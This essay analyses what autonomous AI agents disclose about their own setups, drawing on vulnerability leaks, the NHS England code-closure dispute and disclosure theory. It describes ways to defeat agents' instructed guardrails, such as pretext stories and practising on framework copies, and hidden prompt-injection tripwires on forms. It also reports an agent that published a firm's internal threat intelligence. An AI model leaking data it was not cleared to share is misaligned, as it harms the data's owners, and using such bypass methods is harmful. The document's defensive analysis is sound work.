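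Madhavapeddy then posted the fix publicly so that other programmers could review it. Review normally takes a few days, with a release a week or two later. Within about ten minutes, his website received requests that matched the flaw, and he concluded that somebody was using software to watch public code for changes like his.

The experiment suggests that an agent needs very little direction. But Madhavapeddy doesn't mention a run without the hint, so it is hard to tell how much the hint contributed. The agent might have found the same flaws if he had just asked what was wrong with the code. Even a false rumour might have worked, because the code contained flaws nobody had reported. The requests to his website followed a public fix, which reveals far more than a rumour, so they don't show what attackers can do with a rumour alone. Some of the requests may also have been a coincidence, because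 automated scanners try many common attacks on every website they can find.

Madhavapeddy cites a 2024 experiment that did include a comparison. Fang and colleagues asked an agent based on GPT-4 to exploit 15 known flaws. It exploited 13 (87%) when given the official description of each flaw, and one (7%) without the descriptions. GPT-4 is now very old, and current models find many more flaws unaided. A description therefore probably makes less difference to whether an attacker finds a flaw, though it can still affect which flaw the attacker finds first.

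Attackers also moved quickly in other cases from 2026. According to Madhavapeddy, they first tried to use a flaw in marimo, a programming tool, 9 hours after the advisory appeared, although nobody had published a working attack. For Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, it took 20 hours. UT Austin RSOC's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (2026) describes a WordPress flaw that attackers were using about an hour and a half after the patch came out in July.

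Madhavapeddy also cites Google's M-Trends report, in which the average time between a patch and the first attack fell from about 63 days in 2018–19 to minus 7 days now, meaning that attacks come first on average. This doesn't show that most patches arrive too late, because a few flaws that attackers used secretly for months could pull the average below zero.

### The PHP leak of October 2026

The two PHP flaws, which people called PHP2Shell, could let a stranger run code on a web server without logging in. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains that a developer noticed the first signs of one of them in 2024. Nobody then knew how to exploit it, every proposed fix had serious drawbacks, and the security team could not agree on one.

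On 11 August 2026, the security company Calif reported a working attack, and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying cause. Wiz reported further attacks on 24 August, after using models from Google and OpenAI to help find its first PHP flaw. The PHP team worked on a fix under embargo and planned to release it on 22 October.

The last few days did not go to plan. The timeline below, in UTC, combines the foundation's account, which Willison (2026) quotes, with two other reports. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) gives the earliest date for attempted attacks. *PHP2Shell in the wild* (OffSeq, 2026) covers requests to decoy servers that a security company runs to record what attackers try.

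| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| 17 October | Attackers make their first attempts, according to Arghire |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The flaws' CVE numbers circulate online with a wrong release time and an exaggerated severity score, but no technical details |
| 20 October, 19:30 | The PHP project publishes its advance notice early and brings the release forward by a day |
| 20 October, about 20:00 | Calif mistakenly publishes a video of its attack working, and copies circulate after it deletes the original |
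| 20 October, 21:57 | The first request resembling an attack reaches OffSeq's decoys |
| 21 October, 14:00 | The new release time for the fixes |

The PHP Foundation accuses Chainguard, a supplier of secured software packages, of breaking the security embargo on the flaws (Gooding, 2026, *PHP Foundation Says Chainguard Broke Security Embargo Ahead of Emergency Patches*). Chainguard was one of the companies that knew about the flaws in advance.

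The order of events doesn't establish that a rumour alone set off the attacks. The first request reached OffSeq's decoys almost seven hours after the CVE numbers appeared, but only about two hours after the video. The foundation says the video helped people develop attacks faster. If the attempts on 17 October were aimed at these flaws, some attackers knew about them three days before the public leak, either from someone inside the embargo or from their own research. OffSeq's observations began on 20 October, so they can't confirm or contradict the earlier date.

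The project gave up a day of preparation because of the rumour, even though the rumour contained nothing that would help anyone write an attack. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports that companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on the day of the release.

### Why mass attacks did not follow

Attackers made many attempts in the first days, but there is little evidence that they succeeded. OffSeq saw nine source addresses in 48 hours, using decoys that could record attacks but could not be compromised. By late October, SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported that some attacks had worked. Sanabria, a security analyst who followed the case closely, wrote at the start of the second week that attackers had exploited decoys but that he knew of no breaches. He thought none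 of the publicly available attack programs worked.

The situation may have worsened afterwards. An undated threat summary from OffSeq lists real compromises, including of network devices from Palo Alto Networks, which the earlier reports do not mention. In December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had faced an emergency or overreacted.

Luitjes (2026), in *I want my Wednesday back*, offers a useful explanation for the quiet first days. Luitjes, a freelance developer who warns that he is no specialist in such attacks, studied the best public example he could find. To use it, an attacker had to know the target's exact PHP build and operating system, or try every common combination. Trying them all on a busy site could take days, and the owner would probably notice. Luitjes thought the greatest risk was to small, unprotected sites that revealed their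 version and ran close to the standard configuration.

If he is right, the attackers knew about the flaw but lacked the details of each target, and agents include those details in posts about themselves. An agent that mentions its software version and operating system might save an attacker days of conspicuous guessing.

Arghire (2026), in *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*, reports that another PHP flaw became public two days after the October patches and that the project was still preparing a fix on 19 November. For nearly four weeks, anyone could read about an unfixed flaw in one of the most common pieces of software in the world. But according to OffSeq, the flaw affects only sites with an unusual configuration. The owners of those sites were much safer if they had never described their settings in public.

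### Which hints in an agent's post would work

The OCaml and PHP flaws were in open-source code. An attacker with a hint could search that code, build an attack and test it on a copy without sending anything to the target. An agent's post about its framework can offer the same opportunity. If an OpenClaw agent writes that its approval step sometimes lets a command through, an attacker's agent can look for the reason in OpenClaw's public source code, and any flaw it finds may be exploitable on thousands of other installations.

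A hint about a private setup is harder to use. If the bookshop's owner wrote a small program to sort incoming mail, and the agent remarks that it sometimes misfiles messages, an attacker has no code to read and must run every test through the shop's real mailbox, which takes time and may leave traces. The attacker still learns where to concentrate, but can't turn the remark into an attack in under a minute.

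Instructed guardrails fall in between. An attacker can't read an operator's private instructions, but can install the same framework with the same model and default text, and practise on that copy. The Zenity researchers practised in much this way. Practice is more useful the closer the copy is to the real agent, and an agent that publishes its model and its changes to the default instructions helps attackers make a closer copy. This is a drawback of the openness that helped outsiders compare MJ Rathbun's persona file with OpenClaw's template.

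Agents can also leak hints about other people's software. Madhavapeddy's examples of what might alert an attacker include a question on a mailing list, an odd change in a forgotten branch of a project, and a "context leak", in which an agent reveals something from the text it is working with. Programmers increasingly use agents to find and repair flaws, and some of those agents have blogs. A post that says "I spent today on how our web library handles file names" gives an attacker about as much direction as Madhavapeddy gave his own agent. An agent reviewing its post for secrets would probably look for passwords and see no reason to remove that sentence. The safest rule for its operator is to keep all mention of such work out of public posts until the fix is available.

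### Whether embargoes can survive

Open-source maintainers had begun to doubt the value of embargoes before either leak. In April 2026, Jeremy Stanley wrote on oss-security, a mailing list about open-source software security, that he was "sorely tempted" to stop using them for flaws found with language models. He reasoned that anybody else's model could find the same flaws. In May, Alan Coopersmith pointed out that maintainers of the Linux kernel and of several programs that run the internet's address system seemed to agree.

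*Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (ROI AI, 2026), part of the same discussion, defends private reports, arguing that they let maintainers work at their own pace, whereas a public report adds pressure and helps attackers. ROI AI says it has successfully used language models to collect public posts in which "reckless engineers" spell out vulnerabilities. Its messages came from a sales address, and another participant, Jacob Bachmeyer, suspected that a machine had written them. Still, the claim about collecting careless posts is plausible, and it would apply equally to careless posts by agents.

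Bachmeyer's main argument is that secrecy is worthwhile only if it keeps attackers away, because it leaves fewer people to work on the fix, which may then take longer. He suggests that when two people report the same flaw, maintainers should take it as a sign that others can find it too, and consider ending the embargo so that they can move faster.

By that test, the PHP team could have ended its embargo on the first day, when Calif and OpenAI reported the same cause. But the team had no fix it trusted, and a public report would have left PHP sites exposed for weeks. The embargo lasted 70 days from those reports until the leak, and the first reported attack attempts came on day 67, though somebody may have used the flaws earlier without being noticed. Even so, this looks like a reasonable result for a secret that several organisations shared, and likely a better one than immediate publication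 would have produced.

The number of reports may weaken embargoes more than any single leak. In a comment quoted by Willison, Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying program rclone, wrote that the project had received about 20 security reports in its first ten years and over 40 in the past month. About three-quarters contained something that needed attention. The wait for a CVE number had grown from two or three days to three or four weeks, so he had to publish fixes without one. He had considered merging each fix into the public code as soon as it was ready, which would have been easier, but had decided to keep to the usual process for the time being.

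Madhavapeddy wants maintainers to develop fixes in private and release updates continuously, according to a reader's comment under *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026). The comment says he also wants the companies that deliver web traffic to block an attack before site owners have installed the patch. All three proposals are meant to shorten the time between the first public sign of a flaw and users being safe, and none requires maintainers to publish unfixed flaws.

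PHP's maintainers have particular trouble getting fixes to users quickly because they don't control the servers that run PHP. *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* (Barnes, 2026) reports an interview in which Dusch, of the PHP Foundation, discussed why a PHP fix takes longer to reach users than a browser update. The fix shows attackers where the flaw was, so sites that haven't installed it are in more danger after the release than before.

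A gap in one agent's private setup is much easier to disclose safely. Once the operator has closed it, the agent can describe it in public, because no other copies of the setup need the fix. If the gap came from the framework's defaults, however, other operators still have it, and an attacker's software may read the post long before they do.

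## NHS England and the Government Digital Service: whether hiding code protects it

NHS England, which oversees England's health service, used to publish much of its software on GitHub so that others could reuse it. In spring 2026 it decided that AI had made this too dangerous and began hiding the code. About two weeks later, another part of the British government advised public bodies against hiding their code. Operators of AI agents face much the same choice when they decide what an agent may write about itself.

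### The order to make code private

On 29 April, NHS England sent staff an internal note, SDLC-8. Digital Health News' *NHSE to move away from open source over AI security concerns* (2026) quotes the note's main rule, that "all source code repositories must be private by default" from 11 May. Teams had until 6 May to ask for an exemption, and the Engineering Board would allow public access only for "an explicit and exceptional need".

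The note argued that public repositories reveal design decisions, configuration details and context as well as code, and that new AI models can take in and reason about all of it. It gave Claude Mythos as an example. Anthropic had given an early version of this model only to selected organisations, for defensive work. *Open by Default After AI* (Kimmich and John, 2026) reports that Mythos was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a corporate network, a task that would take a person about 20 hours.

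According to a summary by the charity Patient Safety Learning, NHS England acted after researchers with access to Mythos told it the model could find "pretty severe" flaws in open-source software used across the health service. One of those researchers said restricting access to code "will not improve security". If the flaws were in widely used software that other people maintain, as this account suggests, NHS England could not hide them by closing its own repositories. At most, it could hide which of its services relied on that software.

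NHS England described the restriction as temporary while it assessed the effects of AI. But it had begun moving away from open source before Mythos existed. In December 2025 it took down its web pages on open-source policy and called this a routine clean-up. In *NHS England quietly removes open source policy web pages*, a source told Digital Health News that the real reasons were security and doubts about whether NHS England could maintain open-source projects.

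Estimates of how many repositories closed in May vary. Terence Eden, who helped write the health service's open-source policies, put the number at nearly 200 in *GDS weighs in on the NHS's decision to retreat from open source* (2026). Kimmich and John give a range from nearly 200 to over 850 as of 17 May, depending on the source. The health service has several GitHub accounts, which may explain part of the difference.

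### What the Government Digital Service advised

The Government Digital Service (GDS) sets technology standards for the British government. On 14 May it and its parent department published *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector*. GDS warned against "blanket closure" in response to uncertainty, though it did not name NHS England. It told public bodies to keep code open by default, justify any exceptions, maintain code to a minimum standard and fix flaws faster.

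Open by default still leaves some material private. GDS assumes that passwords, keys and tokens never go into any repository, even a private one. Public code should also leave out internal machine names and network addresses, administrative endpoints (the entry points staff use to control a system), and security controls or thresholds, where these would make an attack materially easier. The bookshop agent's list of fraud signs would count as a security control or threshold.

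A team that wants to keep other code closed needs a short threat model that identifies the attacker, what publication adds and the realistic path to harm. For example, a team running a benefits service might argue that a fraudster would learn the amount above which staff check claims by hand and could keep every false claim just below it. GDS wants such exceptions to be narrow, time-limited and regularly re-approved.

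NHS England's note would probably fail this test. It identifies what publication might reveal, but a rule covering every repository cannot give a realistic path to harm for each one. It also reverses the guidance's burden of proof by requiring a team to have an exceptional reason to publish its code rather than to hide it.

GDS also does not allow teams to keep code secret instead of maintaining it. Its minimum standard requires a named owner, a way for outsiders to report flaws, automated scanning and agreed deadlines for patches. A team can ask for an exception only once its system meets that standard. GDS says systems nobody can safely maintain "should be remediated or retired".

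### Where the dispute stands

Näder (2026) reported on 23 November, in *Public code does not stay public by itself*, that there was no sign of NHS England reversing course. At least 152 more repositories had disappeared from the accounts of four health service organisations since the start of September, and about a third of the total had gone since May. The missing repositories included code for vaccination and screening services and for producing health statistics.

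Näder works for the Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE), which campaigns against the closures, but the count of 152 comes from a public log of missing repositories that others can check. An order to close everything by default would be expected to close far more than a third of the repositories, so either NHS England has approved many exemptions or it has not finished.

Kimmich and John blame weak enforcement in their September analysis for the Open Source Security Foundation. NHS England already had policies that favoured open code, but managers set them aside after an alarming briefing about AI. GDS can publish guidance, but NHS England has considerable independence from it. Kimmich and John compare this with the United States, where federal agencies had to collect software suppliers' signed statements that they followed secure practices. The White House budget office dropped that requirement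 in January 2026, although the technical standard behind it survived. Kimmich and John conclude that enforcement lasts longer when it relies on evidence others can observe, preferably in a form software can read.

Eden filed a freedom of information request for NHS England's internal discussions, and the request was still pending in September. An answer might show whether NHS England had unpublished evidence for the closures.

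### The case for closing the code

GDS concedes the main premise of the argument for closing source code, which is that the code reduces an attacker's uncertainty and speeds up analysis. It also accepts that AI may increase this advantage. As with the PHP and OCaml flaws, an attacker who has the code can look for mistakes without sending requests that the service's owner might notice.

NHS England's note mentions context, which is a further danger because a model can read hundreds of repositories together and connect a server name in one with a design note in another. Few human attackers would have the patience to do this. Alex Reed's blog posts posed the same problem on a smaller scale, since each added a little to what a reader could piece together.

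Searches of British government code in autumn 2026 gave this argument some support. *Researchers ‘god-tier’ flaws and leaked credentials in UK government’s open source codebases* (Kobie, 2026) reports that the security company ControlPlane found problems in two-thirds of 349 public codebases from 33 public bodies. *Researcher Finds 100-Plus Flaws in UK Government Code* (Lojo, 2026) reports more than 100 serious flaws. The researcher, Chris Nesbitt-Smith, used Claude Opus and Sonnet, which anyone can buy access to. At the Planning Inspectorate, which handles planning appeals, he found a working Microsoft credential that had been in public code for 18 months. The credential gave access to every site in the organisation's SharePoint document system.

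Under GDS's rules, that credential should never have been in the code. But people make such mistakes, and fewer people see them in a private repository.

The government has also shown that such a search can be cheap. *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a month of weekly sessions in which teams from nine government organisations used AI models to scan their public code. They made 407 findings for £13,000 in model fees, about £32 each, excluding the time staff spent checking them. The findings included critical flaws, all of which the teams fixed. They found no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the 407, but an attacker could have paid to run the same search.

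Closing the code would at least give NHS England time to do its own search. Saif Abed, a cybersecurity adviser, told Digital Health News that closure was "a sensible temporary step", but he expected a published threat assessment and a funded plan to follow. Kimmich and John found that NHS England had published no threat model as of September.

### The case for keeping it open

Hiding code does not remove its flaws. Attackers can still probe a running service, examine compiled programs and look for weaknesses in the components a system uses. Eden argues in *Does Mythos mean you need to shut down your Open Source repositories?* that most of an organisation's security holes are probably in software it did not write, and that deceptive emails and poor passwords are a bigger risk than subtle errors in its own code.

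Copies of the code survive too. A friend of Eden's archived all of the health service's repositories, and other people may have done the same for malicious reasons. FSFE's *NHS England should not hide public code behind closed doors* (2026) makes the same objection. The archives will never include new code, and they will become inaccurate wherever existing code changes. But a flaw that nobody has fixed is likely to be in code that has not changed, so an attacker could still find it in an archived copy.

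Closing code also makes it harder for outsiders to help. Nesbitt-Smith could find the Planning Inspectorate's credential because the code was public, although the 18-month wait shows that publishing code does not guarantee that anyone will review it. Openness also helped the government's own teams, who could send public code to AI companies with little further review because staff had checked it before releasing it. GDS adds that private code tends to diverge from what other teams use, which makes it harder to reopen later.

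The argument from Mythos also weakens within months. The UK's AI Security Institute found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, perform about as well on hacking tasks as the closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. If that gap held, attackers could download something close to the April version of Mythos between August and November 2026. The argument therefore supports a closure in April that lasted a few months while NHS England fixed its systems, but it is a poor reason to keep withdrawing code in November.

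Closed models have improved as well. OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra have now beaten the institute's most difficult simulated network, according to *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026).

Neither side has measured how much source code helps an attacker. GDS calls the advantage modest and cites "user research", but gives no figures. A fair comparison would have the same models attack similar services with and without the code. The government's scanning project will cover closed code in its second phase, which may provide some evidence. On 1 December, The i Paper's *The 1,300 security flaws lurking in Whitehall* (2026) reported a new total from 18 departments, but a single total cannot show whether closed code is safer. iTnews' *UK says AI trial found more than 1300 security flaws* (2026) attributes the figure to the government.

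GDS has the better argument for most of what NHS England has hidden. Code that calculates health statistics gives an attacker very little, and hiding it stops researchers from checking the results. The case for secrecy is strongest for live configuration and security thresholds, which GDS already tells teams to leave out of the code they publish.

### Anderson's argument that openness makes no difference

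In a 2002 paper, *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued that open and closed systems are equally secure under ideal conditions. He started from engineers' observation that in large programs with many small flaws, the next flaw takes longer to find the more testing has been done. After *t* hours of testing, finding it takes another *t*/*K* hours on average, where *K* is a constant that depends on the program.

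Suppose *K* is 100 and testers have spent 10,000 hours on an open program, fixing every flaw they found. An attacker then needs 100 hours on average to find another. If the program is closed instead, and this makes every search ten times slower, the testers' 10,000 hours achieve only as much as 1,000 hours with the source code, so they leave easier flaws behind. An attacker with the source code could find one of these in 10 hours on average, but an attacker without it needs 100 hours, the same as for the open program.

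In general, if closing the code slows everyone by a factor *λ*, the attacker's time is *λ* × (*t*/*λ*)/*K*, which simplifies to *t*/*K*. Anderson used this result as a starting point for finding what makes open and closed code differ in practice, and the British dispute has several examples.

Closing code slows some people more than others. NHS England's own programmers can still read it, which gives them an advantage over attackers who never saw it. But attackers with archived copies can study the old code as easily as before, while most volunteers who might have reported a flaw will have moved on to other projects.

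The amount of testing also changes when a system is closed, because it loses its outside reviewers, although an open system may never have had any. Anderson's result holds only if testers do the same amount of work either way.

Defenders must also fix the flaws they find. The government's scanning teams warned that "Finding isn't the same as fixing", since every result still had to go through the departments' ordinary repair process. If an organisation takes months to fix each flaw, making flaws easier for everyone to find helps attackers more than defenders, because attackers can act as soon as they find one. The case for open code is therefore much weaker without the faster repairs that GDS emphasises.

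Anderson's argument is about the long run, but whoever first gets a much better model gains a temporary advantage. Anthropic tried to give defenders that advantage by restricting Mythos, but defenders benefit only if they use the time to make repairs.

### Swire's model

Peter Swire, an American law professor, asked when publication tips the balance one way or the other. In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), he compared how much disclosure helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. Defenders include a system's designers as well as other people who can act on the information. Depending on the size of the two effects, he distinguished four situations:

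| | Attackers learn little | Attackers learn a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Defenders gain a lot** | Open source: publish, because reviewers can improve the system | Information sharing: tell those who need to act and weigh the risk of telling more people |
| **Defenders gain little** | Public domain: publication makes little difference to security | Military secrecy: keep it private, as with the route of a troop ship |

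The slogan "there is no security through obscurity" applies best to open-source software. This reasoning depends on attackers being able to discover the design anyway and on designers using the criticism they receive. Neither would be true if a navy published its sailing times, because the enemy would learn something new and no reader could make the ship safer in time.

A blanket rule doesn't account for these differences. NHS England's statistics code probably belongs in the open-source category, and simple web page designs in the public domain. Passwords belong under military secrecy. An unfixed flaw in software that hundreds of hospitals run should be handled through information sharing, as in coordinated disclosure.

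Swire also identified five things that affect how long a hidden defence keeps working: how well it stops a first attack, how many attacks there are, how much attackers learn from each one, how freely they share what they learn, and how readily the defender can change the defence. A pit covered with leaves may catch the first intruder, but later ones who hear about it will walk around it, unless the owner digs another pit somewhere else. Swire argued that hiding is often less effective for computers than for physical defences, because attackers can try thousands of times from a distance and pass on whatever works.

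### Two guardrails in one post

Suppose the bookshop's agent drafts this post for its blog:

> Customers sometimes ask whether they can trust me. I can look up anything anyone has bought here, and my instructions are never to discuss one customer's orders with another. I can also give refunds, but the payment program only sends money back to the card that paid.

The rule about orders is an instructed guardrail, and the rule about refunds is an enforced one. GDS's three questions have different answers for the two rules.

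For the refund rule, the attacker is a thief who wants the shop to send someone else's money to the thief's card. The thief would learn almost nothing from the post, because anyone can discover the rule by buying a book and asking for a refund. Knowing the rule also wouldn't help the thief do harm unless the payment program had a separate flaw. The rule is a security control, but GDS advises leaving those out only where publishing them would make an attack materially easier, so the agent can publish that sentence.

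For the order rule, the attacker might be a man who wants to know what his former wife has been reading. The post tells him that the agent can see her orders and that only an instruction prevents it from revealing them. Without the post, he would have to learn this by questioning the agent, and the owner might notice. He could realistically get the orders by pretending to be her, inventing an emergency or rephrasing the question until the agent answers. The agent should leave the sentence about the order rule out of the post.

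Swire's five variables help explain the difference:

| Variable | Instructed rule about orders | Enforced rule about refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Strength against a first attack | Probably stops most first attempts | Stops all of them if the program works |
| Number of attacks | Each message costs almost nothing | Further attempts meet the same block |
| What attackers learn | Each reply can suggest a better wording | A refusal only confirms the rule |
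| What attackers share | A successful wording may work on other agents that use the same model | They have little to share unless someone finds a flaw |
| How the defender can respond | The owner can rewrite the instruction but can't be sure the new one will work | A developer can fix a flaw and test the repair |

The chance of a leak depends heavily on the number of attempts. Suppose each message has a 1% chance of getting the agent to reveal an order, which is within the range of success rates in the prompt-injection contest mentioned earlier. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* messages is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or about 10% after 10 messages and 63% after 100. If the post helps the attacker choose better wording and triples the chance per message to 3%, these figures rise to about 26% and 95%.

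So if the owner would notice an odd conversation after 10 messages, keeping the instruction secret cuts the risk by more than half. An attacker who can send hundreds of messages unnoticed will probably succeed either way. In practice, attempts are not independent, because an attacker can learn from each reply, so secrecy may stop helping sooner than these figures suggest.

Flaws in code can also be repaired much more completely than flaws in an instruction. If someone finds a flaw in the payment program, the developer can correct the code and run the same test again. That particular flaw is then gone, as Anderson's model requires. If someone gets past the order rule with a story about a funeral, the owner can add a line about funerals, but the next person may try a story about a hospital. Each test teaches the owner something but rules out very few of the possible stories. Publishing the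 instruction therefore helps defenders less than publishing code does, because readers could suggest better wording but couldn't show that it would withstand other stories.

Customers are one group of defenders who would still benefit. They might want to know that a single line of text protects their order history, since they could then shop somewhere else. Their interest gives the owner a reason to act quickly, because withholding the sentence protects them only as long as nobody tries very hard to get at their data.

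The owner could solve the problem by making the order tool require both the order number and the email address used to buy the book before it opens an order. After testing the change, the agent could describe the new rule on its blog, and an attacker would learn only what the shop already asks every customer for.

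## Tenner, agentatwork and ClawdINT: who decides what an agent publishes

People decided what to publish in the dispute over NHS England's code, but an agent with a mailbox can decide for itself. On 2 September 2026, the security expert Bruce Schneier published two emails from self-described AI agents under the title *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* (Schneier, 2026). One agent, Tenner, described its own setup and every obstacle it had met. The other, agentatwork, withheld one fact because publishing it would do harm.

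Schneier called the emails "vaguely coherent" and guessed that the agents had learned from their training text that he is someone to write to about security. When a reader suggested that people might be posing as agents, he replied "Possibly", though he thought both emails read like AI writing. The senders supplied all the figures in the emails.

### What Tenner disclosed

Tenner introduced itself as an instance of Claude working without a person controlling it. It had a rented server, a cryptocurrency wallet containing $4.75, a limited budget for model calls, and 24 hours to raise the wallet's balance to $10. Its three rules were not to use its operator's identity, not to forge documents or defeat identity checks, and never to claim to be human if someone sincerely asked.

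After 20 hours, Tenner had never got far enough to face an identity check. Captchas kept it out of several social networks, and other sites rejected it because of its network address or the age of its account. Payment services took two days to settle, which was too slow for a one-day experiment. A job market for agents let it join without identification, but the only task that would have paid out in time required a stake of $13.27 for a pot of $10.50.

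Tenner risked little by revealing its design, its rules and, through its links, its server's address. A thief could have taken a few dollars, and the experiment had probably ended before Schneier published the email.

Tenner's account of its rules is inconsistent, however. The list only forbids it from claiming to be human when sincerely asked, but later in the email Tenner writes that one of the three rules is to declare itself an AI in the first line of everything it posts, which is much stricter. Only the operator's instructions could confirm which version is right.

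The disclosures about other people's systems matter more. A captcha still works when everyone knows about it, so a spammer would mostly learn which sites to avoid. But Tenner also explained how it had obtained a working email identity without paying or identifying itself, and a spammer could copy that. The method uses public standards and a public service, so experienced spammers may already know it. The large mail providers could have closed the gap by tightening what they accept, so they were the natural people to tell first. Tenner doesn't mention contacting them. It published its full results on its own website, including a machine-readable list of obstacles, and Schneier then passed the explanation on to his readers.

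Tenner complained mainly that websites treat bots that declare themselves exactly like bots that hide, which rewards hiding. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (January 2026) proposes a partial remedy. Each site would publish a file stating what agents may do there, much as sites already do for search engines' crawlers. Willing agents could then follow the rules, and the site could concentrate on blocking the others. The proposal concedes that some sites will not want this. A site would also have no proof that an agent would keep its promise to comply, so Tenner might still have met most of the same captchas.

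### The site that agentatwork did not name

The second agent surveyed Lemmy, a network of independently run discussion sites, many of which require new users to write a short application. It contacted 497 sites and got responses from 477, of which 257 required an application. Eight of those forms, or 3.1%, contained text aimed at machines. The largest site's form includes an instruction for bots to ignore the rest and answer a sum. This uses prompt injection as a defence, since a person would skip the instruction but a language model might obey it and reveal that it is a bot.

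According to agentatwork, 67,110 of the network's 530,509 users, about 13%, belong to a site with such a form. But 58,455 of them are on the largest site, so the percentage overstates how common the practice is. Only three of the eight forms ask for something that a script could check.

One of the eight sites has a form that hides its instruction in characters that don't appear on the screen. Agentatwork left that site's name out of its write-up and dataset. It reasoned that the instruction was meant only for machines, unlike the text on the other seven sites, which anyone could read, and that naming the site would destroy the defence. It still published its survey tool so that others could check the claim.

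The reasoning is good, because a hidden tripwire, like the bookshop's list of fraud signs, stops working once people know about it. As far as the email shows, agentatwork recognised this without being asked. Tenner published every obstacle it had met and doesn't mention considering whether any of them depended on secrecy.

Agentatwork's precaution was weak, though. Anyone who uses the tool to check the claim will also find the site, and at one form a second the whole survey would take about eight minutes. The email also quotes the hidden instruction in full, so a bot's developer could program the bot to ignore it without knowing which site uses it. Worse for the site, a developer who learns that some forms contain invisible characters can strip those characters from every form. Agentatwork admits that these traps catch only naive models.

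Withholding the site's name therefore did the least to hinder a determined attacker, although it does protect the site from casual readers. Agentatwork could have told the site's owner first and let them decide. It could also have given the name to Schneier in confidence and published the totals without the part of the tool that detects hidden text. Readers would then have had to take Schneier's word, which is a weaker check than running the tool themselves but seems adequate for a claim about one discussion site.

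### An internal assessment on ClawdINT

Unlike in the two emails, material that belonged to somebody else's employer did appear on ClawdINT, a platform that the security and privacy researcher Lukasz Olejnik built for AI agents. Olejnik explains in *Intelligence analysis platform for AI Agents (~OpenClaw)* that agents register on their own, choose topics such as geopolitics or cybersecurity, and publish assessments that the platform scores.

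ClawdINT had been running for about a week when an OpenClaw agent published an assessment on it. Olejnik calls the assessment very high quality and well structured in *When your AI agent publishes internal data*. The agent had named its source correctly, but that source was a cybersecurity firm's internal threat intelligence platform, which the agent could apparently access. Someone from the firm asked Olejnik to remove the assessment, and he did so immediately. He doesn't say how many people had read or copied it.

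Olejnik blames the agent's permissions more than its judgement. He writes that an agent with access to several systems will combine what it finds in them, and may not distinguish internal from publishable material unless someone limits its access. The agent did its research well and followed good practice by citing its source, but the citation made the leak worse by revealing that the agent could read the firm's internal platform.

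The text itself may not have looked secret. The same paragraph about a hacking group can appear in a newspaper and in a confidential briefing, but whether the briefing's copy can be shared depends on what its owner has permitted. Security teams already have a way to label text with that permission, and Olejnik ended his account by asking whether a version for AI agents existed yet.

### The Traffic Light Protocol

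Olejnik was referring to the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), a set of labels that tell the recipient of sensitive information how widely they may share it. A British government centre for protecting infrastructure created it in 1999, according to SecurityWeek's *Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 Brings Wording Improvements, Label Changes*. An international association of security teams called FIRST now maintains it and released the current version in 2022, as NCSC New Zealand's *Traffic Light Protocol* notes. FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* defines four labels:

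| Label | Who may receive the information |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals to whom the source gave it |
| TLP:AMBER | People in the recipient's organisation and its clients who need to know; adding "+STRICT" excludes the clients |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not through public channels |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

The source chooses the label, and a recipient who wants to share the information more widely than the label allows must get the source's explicit permission. In an email, the label goes directly before the information it covers. A firm that tells its customers about an unfixed flaw might use TLP:AMBER, then switch to TLP:CLEAR when the fix is out.

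The Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) cannot stop a recipient from ignoring a label. FIRST designed it mainly for people to read and leaves its use in automated exchanges to the designers of those exchanges. A label therefore restrains an agent only if the agent follows it as an instruction, and experiments are needed to measure how reliably agents obey instructions to keep something confidential.

### Whether agents need labels of their own

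The four existing Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) labels would have covered the ClawdINT case. If the firm had marked its briefing TLP:AMBER, any human analyst would have known not to post it. Agents lack software that keeps the label attached when they summarise or combine what they have read.

Such software could give each draft the strictest label of anything in the model's context when it wrote the draft. If an agent read nine public news reports and one TLP:AMBER briefing, its assessment would be labeled TLP:AMBER, and the publishing tool would block it. That would be an enforced guardrail, because it doesn't depend on the model tracking where each sentence came from.

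The drawback is that almost everything could end up restricted. OpenClaw puts the agent's persona and memories into the text for each call. If the bookshop's owner labelled the agent's memory TLP:RED, every draft would also be TLP:RED, and the agent couldn't publish any of them. The owner could avoid this by having a second agent, with no access to the memory, mail or order book, write the posts from notes marked TLP:CLEAR, but the posts would probably be duller. The ClawdINT assessment may have been good partly because its author had read things that other agents hadn't.

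A practitioner's manual, *Safe LLM Research Workflow*, applies the labels before any material reaches the model. It allows material marked TLP:CLEAR into outside AI tools but bars victims' data, credentials and internal records. This is simpler than tracking labels through a draft, and it would have prevented the ClawdINT leak if the firm had applied it to the agent.

Labels help less with what an agent discovers about itself. When the bookshop's agent notices that nobody screens the reviews it downloads, the observation has no label because nobody sent it. If the agent counts as the source, it can mark the discovery TLP:CLEAR and publish it. The sensible default would be to treat the operator as the source of everything the agent learns about its own setup, and for the agent to publish none of it without the operator's permission.

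### Scanning for secrets

Searching each draft for forbidden patterns takes less computing than any other check before publication. In *Two guardrails every autonomous agent needs before it posts in public*, Antaeus describes a program that does this for an agent that builds small tools and writes about them. The patterns take up about 1,200 characters, and the check finishes in well under a tenth of a second. About one draft in 20 fails, and the agent writes a new one. In a trial run, the program caught a real leak in the first draft, where a comment in some example code contained a forbidden string.

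Antaeus's most useful advice is that the publishing software should block every post when the scanner can't run, perhaps because a file is missing or the program takes too long. Antaeus's own system once let posts through in that situation, and nobody noticed for three days. The scanner should also read the headline, which is easy to forget.

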